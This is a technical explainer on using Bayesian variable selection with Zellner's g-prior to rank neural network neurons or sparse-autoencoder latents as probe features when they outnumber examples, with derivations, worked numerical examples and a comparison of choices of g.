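# Bayesian variable selection with g-priors for ranking a neural network's internal features when features outnumber examples

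## What is being selected, and why are there more features than examples?

Bayesian variable selection is a family of methods for working out which of many candidate variables belong in a regression, an equation that predicts one quantity from others. A statistician gives every possible set of variables a probability before seeing the data, then revises it according to how well the set accounts for the data. Zellner's g-prior is an assumption about the likely size of the regression coefficients that lets the statistician revise the probabilities with a short formula.

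Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, face the same kind of problem. They run a network on a few hundred inputs, record thousands of internal quantities and ask which ones account for the output. The g-prior is an obvious tool to try, though no published study appears to have used it for this. The first obstacle is that the quantities far outnumber the inputs.

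### Neurons, latents and probes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and the numbers those layers produce are its activations. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, and in most interpretability work a neuron is one hidden unit of such a block. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron's activation as the single number it outputs after the block's nonlinear step. The neuron then multiplies one fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

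A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies another kind of candidate. It is a second network, which a researcher trains to rewrite the first one's activations as a combination of a few directions out of many. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe two steps, an encoder and a decoder. Written out entry by entry, they are:

$$z_j = \sigma(e_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

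Here x is the list of activations at one layer, and the SAE latents z_j form a longer list. Latent j measures x along its own direction e_j and adds z_j times a second direction, d_j, to the rebuilt list x̂. The terms b_j and c are constants. The function σ leaves most latents at zero on any given input, and training brings x̂ close to x.

A probe is a simple model, most often a linear one, that predicts some output y from features of either kind. Every input on which the researcher records both the activations and the output is one probe example. With the n examples as rows and the p candidate features as columns, the recordings form the activation matrix X, and the linear model for example i is

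$$y_i = \alpha + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_p x_{ip} + \varepsilon_i$$

where α is a constant, β_j is the coefficient of feature j and ε_i is the error. Least squares picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. R² is the share of the variation in y that the fitted values then account for.

The output y can be two quite different things. It may be a label that people supply, such as whether a text is harmful. Or it may be a number that the network itself computes, such as the difference between its logits (the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens) for two answers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this matters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that it adds the token "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth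 Gospel. For a probe of the logit of "John" this neuron is an excellent candidate. For a probe of the label "this text concerns computer security" it is a poor one, since a large coefficient on it would sweep in the Gospel prompts as well. (With either kind of output, a feature that predicts y need not be a cause of it.)

### The choice of candidates

A selection method can only pick among the columns of X, so researchers must choose which units the columns represent before doing any statistics. For several years, most of the field avoided using neurons, although they seem the obvious choice. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

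The leading explanation was superposition. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons adds the concepts' representations together. In their illustration, a vision network's activations for an elephant plus its activations for a pink ball come close to its activations for a picture of both. If each input contains only a few of the possible concepts, sparse coding can in principle separate them, which is the argument for using SAEs. Under superposition, a regression on neurons would spread one concept's effect over many coefficients, so SAE latents would be better variables for the regression.

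Several publications in 2026 reopened the question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that the field had misread its early evidence. He treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and warns that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what one regards as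 a single thing.

Shone and Dunlap studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But a neuron that contributes one concept at a time can still contribute unrelated concepts on different inputs, and a regression gives it a single coefficient for all of them.

Other researchers were less enthusiastic. According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but no significant update to the big picture. Cammarata grants that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. A regression on sets of neurons would address a closely related question.

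Variable selection faces a further problem, often overlooked in the argument over legible neurons, because an output can need ten thousand neurons even if each has a clear job. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the loss (the model's prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that this count left out an expert that is always on, and that with it included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the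 number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

Those counts cover everything a model predicts, and a single logit difference on a narrow family of prompts may well need far fewer neurons. But Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So the 2026 work makes neurons more attractive candidates than they were in 2023, because a reader can more often make sense of a top-ranked neuron, but it gives much less reason to expect a few neurons to account for an output.

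The choice of unit also affects how the researcher should build X. If a neuron's positive and negative poles have different effects, a single column forces the same coefficient on both. It would be better to give each pole its own column, although this doubles p. If the units are latents, X omits whatever part of x the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

### More features than examples

A researcher who writes 200 prompts by hand and studies an SAE with 32,768 latents has about 164 candidate features for every example. Features also outnumber examples if the researcher records every neuron in the network instead, since inneratom-ai's shares and counts imply about 37,000 neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model and about 1.3 million in the largest. Many latents will stay at zero on all 200 prompts, and the researcher can drop those columns because the data provide no evidence about them. But if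 60 latents are active on each prompt and the prompts share none of them, 12,000 columns remain, which is still 60 times the number of examples.

More examples would solve the problem, and sometimes they are easy to get. When y is the network's own output on ordinary text, each new example takes one run of the network. Examples are scarce when someone has to construct prompts that isolate one behaviour, or when people must supply the labels. n also overstates how much information the examples contain about any one neuron. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activation or below the 3rd. On 200 prompts that resemble ordinary text, a given neuron would exceed its 97th percentile about six times.

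Two examples and three features are enough to show what happens to least squares. Call the features A, B and C, and leave out the constant:

| | A | B | C | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Example 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A perfect fit requires β_A + β_C = 2 and β_B + β_C = 3. For any number t, the coefficients β_A = 2 − t, β_B = 3 − t and β_C = t satisfy both equations. Feature C drops out when t = 0, A when t = 2, and B when t = 3, where A's coefficient is also negative. All these solutions have zero error, but their predictions for new data differ. For a third example in which every feature equals 1, the prediction is 5 − t, which can be any number.

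The perfect fit is also not evidence that the features are related to y. If the last column held any other two numbers, a and b, the coefficients a − t, b − t and t would fit them perfectly too. In general, least squares fits any y with zero error whenever the rows of X are linearly independent, which is possible only if p is at least n. R² would therefore be 1 even if the researcher shuffled the outputs. The solutions fill a flat space of p − n dimensions, which is 32,568 dimensions for 32,768 latents and 200 prompts.

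### Shrinking, selecting and ranking

To get a single answer, the researcher has to add something to least squares. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients. With a penalty weight of 1, it gives A, B and C the coefficients 0.375, 0.875 and 1.25. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients, meaning that it pulls them as a group towards zero. The resulting equation fits the examples a little less accurately and still includes every feature. On an SAE, ridge regression would typically return thousands of small non-zero coefficients.

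Selection means deciding which features to include in the equation. In the small example, we cannot choose by fit alone, because {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} all fit perfectly.

A researcher who wants to know which features to examine first needs only a ranking from most to least important. Bayesian variable selection ranks features by the probability that each belongs in the equation. Sorting them by the size of their coefficients would be simpler, but that size depends on the units. If all of C's recorded values are divided by ten, a least-squares fit on the same set of features gives C a coefficient ten times as large, though nothing in the network has changed.

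### A Bayesian choice between two features

If we leave out B, the researcher has four feature sets to choose from: the empty set, {A}, {C} and {A, C}. The prior over feature sets is the probability of each before seeing the data, say 1/4. The coefficients also need a prior. To keep the arithmetic simple, we let each coefficient in the equation be −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and assume the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.

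The likelihood is how probable the observed outputs are under particular coefficients. Apart from a constant factor that cancels later, it equals exp(−S/2), where S is the sum of squared errors. For {C} with a coefficient of 3, the predictions are 3 and 3, the outputs are 2 and 3, S is 1, and the likelihood is 0.607. A coefficient of 1 gives 0.082, and the negative coefficients give likelihoods close to 0. The marginal likelihood of {C} is its likelihood averaged over the prior, which here is the sum of the four likelihoods divided by four, or 0.172.

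| Feature set | Highest likelihood | Marginal likelihood | Bayes factor against the empty set | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 1 | 0.01 |
| {A} | 0.0067 | 0.0034 | 2.3 | 0.01 |
| {C} | 0.607 | 0.172 | 115 | 0.64 |
| {A, C} | 1 | 0.090 | 60 | 0.34 |

A Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. The data are 115 times as probable under {C} as under the empty set, and about 51 times as probable under {C} as under {A}. Each set's posterior probability is its marginal likelihood times its prior probability, divided by the sum of those products over all four sets.

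The pair {A, C} fits the data perfectly with coefficients −1 and 3, but it still ranks below C alone. Its marginal likelihood is an average over all sixteen possible combinations of coefficients, most of which fit badly. This averaging penalizes larger sets for their flexibility, so Bayesian selection doesn't favor a set just because it can fit the data perfectly, and it needs no separate penalty on the set's size.

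A feature's posterior inclusion probability is the total posterior probability of the sets that contain it. For C that is 0.64 + 0.34 = 0.98, and for A it is 0.01 + 0.34 = 0.35. C ranks first. Whether A is selected depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

All of these figures depend on the prior for the coefficients. If each coefficient can instead be any odd number from −29 to 29, again with equal probability, the Bayes factor drops from 115 to 15 for {C} and from 60 to 1.2 for {A, C}. The outputs and the best fits are the same, but the average now includes many more coefficients that predict badly. The g-prior replaces the list of permitted values with a normal distribution, and g sets its width.

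## How does a g-prior score a set of features?

To score a feature set, a statistician needs a model of the outputs and a prior for every unknown in it. For a set of q features, the model is the linear equation with only those q columns:

$$y = \alpha\mathbf{1} + X\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here **1** is a column of ones, β is the list of q coefficients, and the errors are independent and normal with variance σ². In this section, X contains only the chosen columns, each with its mean subtracted. Subtracting the means changes the intercept α but not β.

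Liang, Paulo and colleagues (2008), in *Mixtures of g Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection*, give the priors that most of the literature now means by "the g-prior":

$$p(\alpha, \sigma^2) \propto \frac{1}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \beta \mid \sigma^2 \sim N\big(0,\; g\sigma^2 (X'X)^{-1}\big)$$

The matrix X'X measures how much each feature varies over the examples and how the features vary together. It must be invertible, which rules out sets with too many features for the examples to determine their coefficients.

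The prior is flat over the intercept α and the logarithm of the noise variance σ². It is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite, so its height is an arbitrary constant. Because α and σ² appear in the model for every set of features, including the empty one, this constant cancels when we divide one marginal likelihood by another. It would not cancel for a coefficient in β that appears in only one of the two models. If that coefficient had a flat prior, doubling the prior's height would double the Bayes factor in favor of the model that includes it. *Benchmark Priors for Bayesian Model Averaging* (Fernández, Ley and Steel) therefore uses improper priors only for the shared parameters and a g-prior for the rest.

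### What Zellner wanted

A normal prior on ten coefficients needs ten variances and 45 covariances. *Regularization in regression* (2010) describes specifying the whole covariance matrix as "a tremendous task". The econometrician Arnold Zellner proposed the g-prior in the 1980s. *Regression and Variable Selection* (Marin and Robert, 2014) explains that he wanted to let experimenters supply a rough guess at the coefficients without working out how they should be correlated.

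Zellner took the prior's correlations from least squares. Across repeated experiments with the same X and fresh noise, the least-squares estimates have covariance σ²(X'X)⁻¹. The g-prior multiplies this matrix by g, so the researcher has one number to choose. Zellner's original version let the researcher centre the prior on any guess at β, which included the intercept. For variable selection the usual centre is zero, which Chipman, George and McCulloch (2001) describe in *The Practical Implementation of Bayesian Model Selection* as neutral between positive and negative effects.

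With a single feature, the prior standard deviation of β is σ√(g/n)/s, where s is the feature's standard deviation over the examples. If g equals n, this is σ/s, so under the prior a one-standard-deviation change in the feature typically moves the output by about as much as the noise does.

The g-prior can also be understood as the result of an imaginary earlier experiment. Suppose that experiment used the same inputs, every output equaled α, and the noise variance was gσ². Someone who started with a flat prior on β and saw those results would end up with exactly the g-prior, as Held, Sabanés Bové and Gravestock point out in *Approximate Bayesian Model Selection with the Deviance Statistic* (2015). They interpret n/g as the size of this prior sample. With n = 100 and g = 100, the prior counts for as much as one example.

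Fernández and colleagues consider it legitimate to build the prior from X, although this may look like using the data twice, because the prior does not depend on y and the whole analysis takes X as given. But if a researcher switches to prompts on which a neuron varies twice as much, the prior on its coefficient becomes half as wide, even though the network is the same. The g-prior is hard to defend as anyone's actual belief about a network, but easier to defend as a convention that gives comparable scores.

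### Shrinking the coefficients

Write β̂ for the least-squares estimate and v for the outputs after subtracting their mean. For any β, the sum of squared errors is its minimum plus a term for the distance from β̂:

$$\lVert v - X\beta \rVert^2 = \mathrm{RSS} + (\beta - \hat\beta)'X'X(\beta - \hat\beta)$$

RSS is the residual sum of squares, the error that remains at the best fit. The prior adds β'X'Xβ/g to this expression. Both terms in β contain the same matrix, so they combine into a single square and a remainder:

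$$(\beta-\hat\beta)'X'X(\beta-\hat\beta) + \frac{1}{g}\beta'X'X\beta = \frac{1+g}{g}(\beta-m)'X'X(\beta-m) + \frac{1}{1+g}\hat\beta'X'X\hat\beta$$

$$m = \frac{g}{1+g}\,\hat\beta$$

The posterior for β is therefore centred on m, the least-squares estimate multiplied by g/(1+g). With g = 100 the multiplier is 0.990, so an estimate of 3 becomes 2.97. With g = 1 the same estimate becomes 1.5.

The g-prior shrinks every coefficient in the set by the same proportion, so their signs and ratios don't change. Maruyama and George (2011), in *Fully Bayes Factors with a Generalized g-Prior*, consider this a weakness. Least squares estimates some combinations of coefficients precisely and others badly, and they think the badly estimated ones should shrink more. The g-prior gives those combinations the largest variance. Their alternative prior corrects this, but the resulting score depends on more than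 R². Zellner's version keeps the algebra short.

### From the prior to the Bayes factor

To get the marginal likelihood, we integrate out the three unknowns one at a time. We drop factors that are the same for every feature set, since they cancel when we compare sets.

The total squared error is the sum of n(α − ȳ)² and ‖v − Xβ‖², where ȳ is the mean output. Integrating the likelihood over the intercept α turns the first term's contribution into a constant times σ, so the likelihood's factor of σ⁻ⁿ becomes σ⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾.

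**The coefficients.** Let T = v'v be the total variation in y. By the definition of R², RSS is (1 − R²)T and β̂'X'Xβ̂ is R²T. Once the square in β has been integrated out, the exponent is −A/(2σ²), with

$$A = (1-R^2)T + \frac{R^2T}{1+g} = T\,\frac{1+g(1-R^2)}{1+g}$$

Integrating over β also leaves a factor of (1+g)^(−q/2) in front. The normal prior has the constant g^(−q/2)|X'X|^(1/2)σ^(−q), and the Gaussian integral contributes (g/(1+g))^(q/2)|X'X|^(−1/2)σ^q. The determinants and the powers of σ cancel in the product.

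**The noise variance.** The last integral is a standard one:

$$(1+g)^{-q/2}\int_0^\infty (\sigma^2)^{-\frac{n-1}{2}-1}\, e^{-A/(2\sigma^2)}\, d\sigma^2 \;\propto\; (1+g)^{-q/2} A^{-\frac{n-1}{2}}$$

For the empty set, q and R² are both zero and A is just T. Dividing the one result by the other removes T and gives the Bayes factor against the empty set:

$$\mathrm{BF} = \frac{(1+g)^{(n-1-q)/2}}{[1+g(1-R^2)]^{(n-1)/2}}$$

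Liang and colleagues write it in this form. *Inferences in Bayesian variable selection problems with large model spaces* (García-Donato and Martínez-Beneito, 2018) replaces 1 − R² with an equal quantity, the ratio of the set's squared error to the empty set's.

A rearrangement separates the gain from fitting well from the cost of size:

$$\mathrm{BF} = \underbrace{\left[1 - \frac{g}{1+g}R^2\right]^{-(n-1)/2}}_{\text{fit}} \times \underbrace{(1+g)^{-q/2}}_{\text{size}}$$

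The bracket is the share of variation left unexplained after R² is reduced slightly. A smaller share gives a larger fit factor. Because the bracket is raised to a power that grows with n, the same R² is much stronger evidence in a larger sample.

The size factor divides the score by √(1+g) for every feature in the set. This divisor is also the ratio of the prior's width to the posterior's width for each coefficient, so a wider prior carries a larger penalty per feature, as it did when the permitted coefficients ran from −29 to 29.

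### One neuron, then two

Suppose a researcher records a logit difference on 100 prompts and finds that one neuron, J, accounts for 20% of its variation. With g = 100, the numerator of the Bayes factor is 101⁴⁹ and the denominator is 81^49.5. Logarithms make the sum manageable:

$$\ln \mathrm{BF} = 49 \times 4.6151 - 49.5 \times 4.3944 = 8.616, \qquad \mathrm{BF} \approx 5{,}500$$

The outputs are about 5,500 times as probable under {J} as under the empty set. Adding a second neuron, K, which is uncorrelated with J and accounts for 1% of the variation by itself, raises R² to 0.21. The numerator becomes 101^48.5 and the denominator 80^49.5, so the Bayes factor falls to about 1,015, or 0.18 times its value for {J}. The better fit multiplies the Bayes factor by (81/80)^49.5 = 1.85, but the extra coefficient divides it by √101 = 10.05.

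If the four possible sets have equal prior probability, the results are:

| Feature set | R² | Fit factor | Size factor | Bayes factor | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| {J} | 0.20 | 55,450 | 1/10.05 | 5,500 | 0.84 |
| {K} | 0.01 | 1.64 | 1/10.05 | 0.16 | 0.00002 |
| {J, K} | 0.21 | 102,550 | 1/101 | 1,015 | 0.16 |

J's posterior inclusion probability is above 0.999 and K's is 0.16. A second neuron would have to raise R² from 0.20 to about 0.237 for the pair to score the same as {J}. A single neuron scores the same as the empty set when its R² is 0.046, which is a correlation of about 0.21 with the output.

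Because the two thresholds differ, the evidence can count against a neuron on its own but favour adding it to J. For example, a neuron that is uncorrelated with J and has an R² of 0.04 gets a Bayes factor of 0.74 alone, mild evidence against it. Adding it to J raises R² to 0.24 and multiplies the score by 1.22, mild evidence for it. J accounts for a fifth of the variation, so the second neuron's 4% is a larger share of what is left. A researcher who screened neurons one at a time would discard this one, even though the evidence slightly favours pairing it with J.

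### What the score depends on

Once g is fixed, the formula uses only n, q and R² from the data. Maruyama and George trace this to the prior's covariance, which copies that of the least-squares estimate. As a result, the features' variances and correlations affect the score only through R², so scoring a set requires only one least-squares fit.

For sets of equal size, the Bayes factor gives the same order as R². A researcher who scores thousands of neurons singly therefore gets the same ranking as from squared correlations, and the prior adds only a scale for reading the evidence. The method changes the ranking only when the researcher compares sets of different sizes or computes inclusion probabilities. Two sets with the same size and R² tie even if one fits all the prompts moderately well and the other's R² comes from a single extreme prompt.

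The units of the features don't affect the score. Rescaling a feature changes the size of its coefficient, but the g-prior widens or narrows in the same proportion, and the fitted values stay the same. This is convenient for SAE latents, whose scale is partly a convention, because doubling a latent's activations and halving its decoder direction leaves the reconstructed activations unchanged.

Other simple priors lack this property. Chipman and colleagues compare the g-prior with one that gives the coefficients independent normal distributions of equal variance, and note that the effect of this second prior depends on how the predictors are scaled. Suppose the coefficient of neuron J has prior variance σ². If J's standard deviation over the 100 prompts is 1, the Bayes factor is again 5,500. If the researcher records J in units that make its standard deviation 0.1, the Bayes factor drops to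 about 130, and if they make it 10, the Bayes factor is about 630. Rescaling every column to a standard deviation of 1 would remove the problem, but Chipman and colleagues warn that outliers and skewed distributions complicate this. Their warning applies here because latents that are zero on most prompts are extremely skewed.

Shifting or rescaling y makes no difference either, because of the priors on α and σ². *Prior-data fitted networks for variable selection* (2026) describes a neural network that uses these invariances to estimate inclusion probabilities from standardized data alone. To check the estimates, the paper computes the exact probabilities from the closed form for problems with 8 to 12 candidate features, enumerating all 256 to 4,096 feature sets in each problem.

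Replacing the features in a set with an equal number of linearly independent mixtures of them also leaves R² and q unchanged, and therefore the score. For example, two neurons can be replaced with their sum and their difference. A g-prior score for a single set therefore cannot help decide whether neurons or some rotated directions are the natural units of a network. Nonlinear changes, such as taking the logarithm of a feature or splitting a neuron into its positive and negative poles, can change the fit and therefore the score.

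### AIC, BIC and RIC

Researchers who have never used a g-prior may have used something very close to it. Several older criteria for choosing variables take the variation that a set explains and subtract a fixed penalty F for each feature:

$$\frac{R^2T}{\sigma^2} - Fq$$

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) sets F to 2, based on expected information loss. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which approximates a Bayes factor in large samples, sets F to log n. The risk inflation criterion (RIC) sets F to 2 log p to limit the worst-case increase in prediction error from choosing among p candidates.

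George and Foster (2000) showed in *Calibration and Empirical Bayes Variable Selection* that these criteria correspond to Bayesian selection with particular settings of the prior. The match is exact when σ² is known. In that case there is no integral over the noise variance, and the logarithm of the Bayes factor is

$$\ln \mathrm{BF} = \frac{g}{2(1+g)}\left[\frac{R^2T}{\sigma^2} - Fq\right], \qquad F = \frac{1+g}{g}\ln(1+g)$$

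If all feature sets have equal prior probability, ranking them by posterior probability gives the same order as ranking them by the criterion with penalty F. Chipman and colleagues give the value of g that corresponds to each criterion. The last two columns of the table are for 100 prompts and an SAE with 32,768 latents. The final column is the square root of F, which is how many standard errors a feature's coefficient must be from zero before adding the feature improves the criterion.

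| Criterion | Penalty F | Matching g | F in this case | Standard errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2 | about 3.92 | 2 | 1.4 |
| BIC | log n | about n | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| RIC | 2 log p | about p² | 20.8 | 4.6 |

With the noise variance estimated from the residuals, J's coefficient is 4.9 standard errors from zero. When K is added to the model containing J, K's coefficient is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. All three criteria would keep J and leave out K, even if J had been one of 32,768 candidates.

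The correspondence is only approximate when σ² is unknown, as it nearly always is. In the two-neuron example, the evidence was against including a feature on its own but in favour of including it alongside J. This reversal depends on σ² being unknown. When σ² is known, the Bayes factors of uncorrelated features multiply.

A g-prior with fixed g offers little beyond BIC or RIC to a researcher who wants only the single best set of features. Its advantage is that it also gives each feature an inclusion probability. Those probabilities depend heavily on g, and for this SAE the values of g that match the three criteria range from about 4 to about a billion.

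## How should g be set?

Neuron J accounts for 20% of the variation in a logit difference over 100 prompts. Its Bayes factor against the empty set is about 5,500 with g = 100 and about 630 with g = 10,000. Under the RIC rule, g = p², with 32,768 candidates, the Bayes factor is 1.9, which is hardly any evidence. The neuron's coefficient is 4.9 standard errors from zero in all three cases, and its estimate changes by less than 1%.

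As g grows, the fit factor levels off, while the size factor, 1/√(1+g), keeps falling toward zero. For J, the fit factor is already 55,450 at g = 100, and its upper limit, (1 − R²)^(−(n−1)/2), is about 62,700. Widening the prior beyond g = 100 therefore adds almost nothing to J's score for fit but keeps increasing the penalty for size. Once g passes about 3.9 billion, the Bayes factor drops below 1 and counts as evidence against J. A researcher who kept g = p² and doubled the number of candidates to 65,536 would pass that point and get a Bayes factor of 0.96.

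### Bartlett's paradox

As g goes to infinity, the Bayes factor of any feature set that fits imperfectly goes to zero. Statisticians call this Bartlett's paradox because people choose a very wide prior to assume little, yet it determines the result of a model comparison in advance. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) illustrates the paradox with a test of whether a normal mean is zero, and warns that the prior can dominate such comparisons even in large samples.

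Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2012), in *Criteria for Bayesian model choice with application to variable selection*, therefore require that the prior on the coefficients be neither improper nor arbitrarily vague. They also point out that errors in the prior's width compound as coefficients are added. A prior twice as wide as it should be does little harm to a model with one coefficient, but with 50 it changes the Bayes factor by a factor of 2⁵⁰, about a million billion.

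The choice g = p² is still defensible, because it divides J's score by roughly the number of candidates, which is a reasonable penalty for having searched through them all. But the prior over feature sets can apply the same penalty, and a researcher who uses both will penalize the search twice.

### The information paradox

A fixed g also causes trouble when the fit is very good. As R² approaches 1, the evidence for the feature set seems to grow without limit, but the Bayes factor approaches a finite value, (1+g)^((n−1−q)/2). Liang and colleagues call this the information paradox.

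For a small set of features, the limit on the Bayes factor is too high to matter. With one feature, 100 prompts and g = 100, it is about 10⁹⁸. Mulder, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *On the Ubiquity of Information Inconsistency for Conjugate Priors*, calculated the limit for a test of a single mean with g = n. It is 36 with five observations, about 48,500 with ten and 1.8 × 10¹¹ with twenty, and they see no practical problem with more than six observations. But if the errors are almost perfectly correlated and the prior keeps the same width, the limit for twenty observations falls to 724. Prompts written from one template could well have correlated errors.

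The limit does matter when a set has nearly as many features as there are examples. With 10 prompts, 8 features and g = 10, the Bayes factor cannot exceed √11, or about 3.3. Whether that is too low depends on how well eight useless features would fit. If y is normal noise, R² follows a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 1/2, whose mean is 0.89. The table gives the chance that noise reaches a given R², and the Bayes factor under a fixed g and two alternatives described below.

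| R² | Chance under pure noise | g = 10 | g estimated from the data | Hyper-g prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 22% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.9999 | 2.2% | 3.3 | 21 | 3.6 |
| 0.999999 | 0.22% | 3.3 | 208 | 5.9 |

One in 46 sets of eight noise features reaches a seemingly overwhelming R² of 0.9999. Just 100 candidate features give 186 billion sets of eight, and if y were noise, we would expect about 400 million of them to reach an R² of 0.999999. When searching that many sets, a Bayes factor that stays near 3 does less harm than one that climbs into the hundreds.

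The limit also fits with a property that Bayarri and colleagues consider an advantage of the g-prior. When q = n − 1, least squares fits any output perfectly and the Bayes factor is 1 for every g. They argue that a sample just large enough to determine the coefficients should not favor either model. Within the family of priors they study, only a prior covariance proportional to the covariance of the least-squares estimates guarantees this. But they also think the Bayes factor should be able to grow without bound as soon as there is one more example.

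Their demand matters more for networks than for most data. In most transformers a logit difference is an exact linear function of the final layer's normalized activations, so a feature set can fit perfectly because it contains the right terms. If a researcher is comparing only a handful of sets, the limit on the Bayes factor hides this. Running more prompts fixes the problem, since each one multiplies the limit by √(1+g).

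### Fixed and estimated values

The usual fixed choices are g = n, known as the unit information prior; g = p²; and g = max(n, p²), the benchmark rule that Fernández, Ley and Steel recommended after comparing many alternatives. When features outnumber examples, p² is larger than n, so the benchmark rule becomes g = p². Mukhopadhyay (2015), in *A Mixture of g-priors for Variable Selection*, favors g = n², based on theory for problems in which p grows but stays below n. None of these values depends on y, so none removes the information paradox.

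Empirical Bayes methods estimate g from the outputs. The local version picks the g that maximizes each feature set's own Bayes factor, which Liang and colleagues give as

$$\hat g = \max(F - 1,\; 0), \qquad F = \frac{R^2/q}{(1-R^2)/(n-1-q)}$$

F is the standard statistic for testing whether all the coefficients in a set are zero. For J it is 24.5, so ĝ is 23.5 and the Bayes factor is about 7,700, the highest value any g can give. As R² approaches 1, ĝ and the Bayes factor both go to infinity, which resolves the information paradox.

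The local estimate can never produce evidence against a feature set, which is a drawback for a method that must dismiss thousands of features. Because g = 0 is always available, the Bayes factor never falls below 1. Neuron K, for example, accounts for 1% of the variation and has an F just below 1, so ĝ is 0 and the Bayes factor is exactly 1.

The global version estimates one g for all sets by maximizing their average marginal likelihood, weighted by the prior over feature sets. It pools information across sets, but there are 2^p sets to average over, so Liang and colleagues suggest using only those that a random search visits. Both versions use the outputs to choose the prior, which many Bayesians object to.

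### Giving g a distribution

A mixture of g-priors treats g as one more unknown. The marginal likelihood becomes an average over g, so the Bayes factor is

$$\mathrm{BF} = \int_0^\infty \frac{(1+g)^{(n-1-q)/2}}{[1+g(1-R^2)]^{(n-1)/2}}\; p(g)\, dg$$

This is a one-dimensional integral however many features the set contains, so the calculation stays cheap. The main proposals for p(g) are:

$$\begin{aligned}
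\text{Zellner–Siow:}\quad & \sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2\pi}}\; g^{-3/2}\, e^{-n/(2g)} \\
\text{hyper-}g\text{:}\quad & \tfrac{a-2}{2}\,(1+g)^{-a/2}, \quad a > 2 \\
\text{hyper-}g/n\text{:}\quad & \tfrac{a-2}{2n}\,(1+g/n)^{-a/2}, \quad a > 2 \\
\text{beta-prime:}\quad & \propto\; g^{(n-q)/2 - 7/4}\,(1+g)^{-(n-q-1)/2} \\
\text{robust:}\quad & \tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{n+1}{q+1}}\;(1+g)^{-3/2}, \quad g > \tfrac{n+1}{q+1} - 1
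\end{aligned}$$

The Zellner–Siow prior, from 1980, is the oldest and gives the coefficients a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails than a normal one. Liang and colleagues introduced hyper-g and hyper-g/n, usually with a = 3. Maruyama and George chose the exponents of the beta-prime density so that the integral has a simple closed form. Bayarri and colleagues derived the recommended settings of the robust prior from their list of criteria, and the integral for this prior also has a closed form.

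All five densities remove the information paradox because they fall off slowly as g increases. At R² = 1 the integrand is (1+g)^((n−1−q)/2) p(g), and Liang and colleagues show that the paradox disappears exactly when its integral is infinite. For hyper-g, this requires a to be at most n − q + 1. Even then, the Bayes factor can grow very slowly as R² approaches 1. In the example with 10 prompts and 8 features, the hyper-g Bayes factor is only 5.9 when R² is 0.999999.

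Li and Clyde (2015), in *Mixtures of g-Priors in Generalized Linear Models*, note that suitable mixtures avoid Bartlett's paradox too. The researcher no longer sets a single width that can be too large, and the integral gives most weight to the values of g that suit the data. Here are the results for J and K, with a = 3 and Zellner's covariance throughout:

| Choice of g | Bayes factor of J | Bayes factor of K |
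|---|---|---|
| g = n = 100 | 5,500 | 0.16 |
| g = n² = 10,000 | 630 | 0.016 |
| g = p² (32,768 candidates) | 1.9 | 0.00005 |
| Local empirical Bayes | 7,700 | 1 |
| Zellner–Siow | 4,000 | 0.13 |
| Hyper-g | 2,600 | 0.65 |
| Hyper-g/n | 3,600 | 0.14 |
| Beta-prime | 2,600 | 0.08 |
| Robust | 3,900 | 0.12 |

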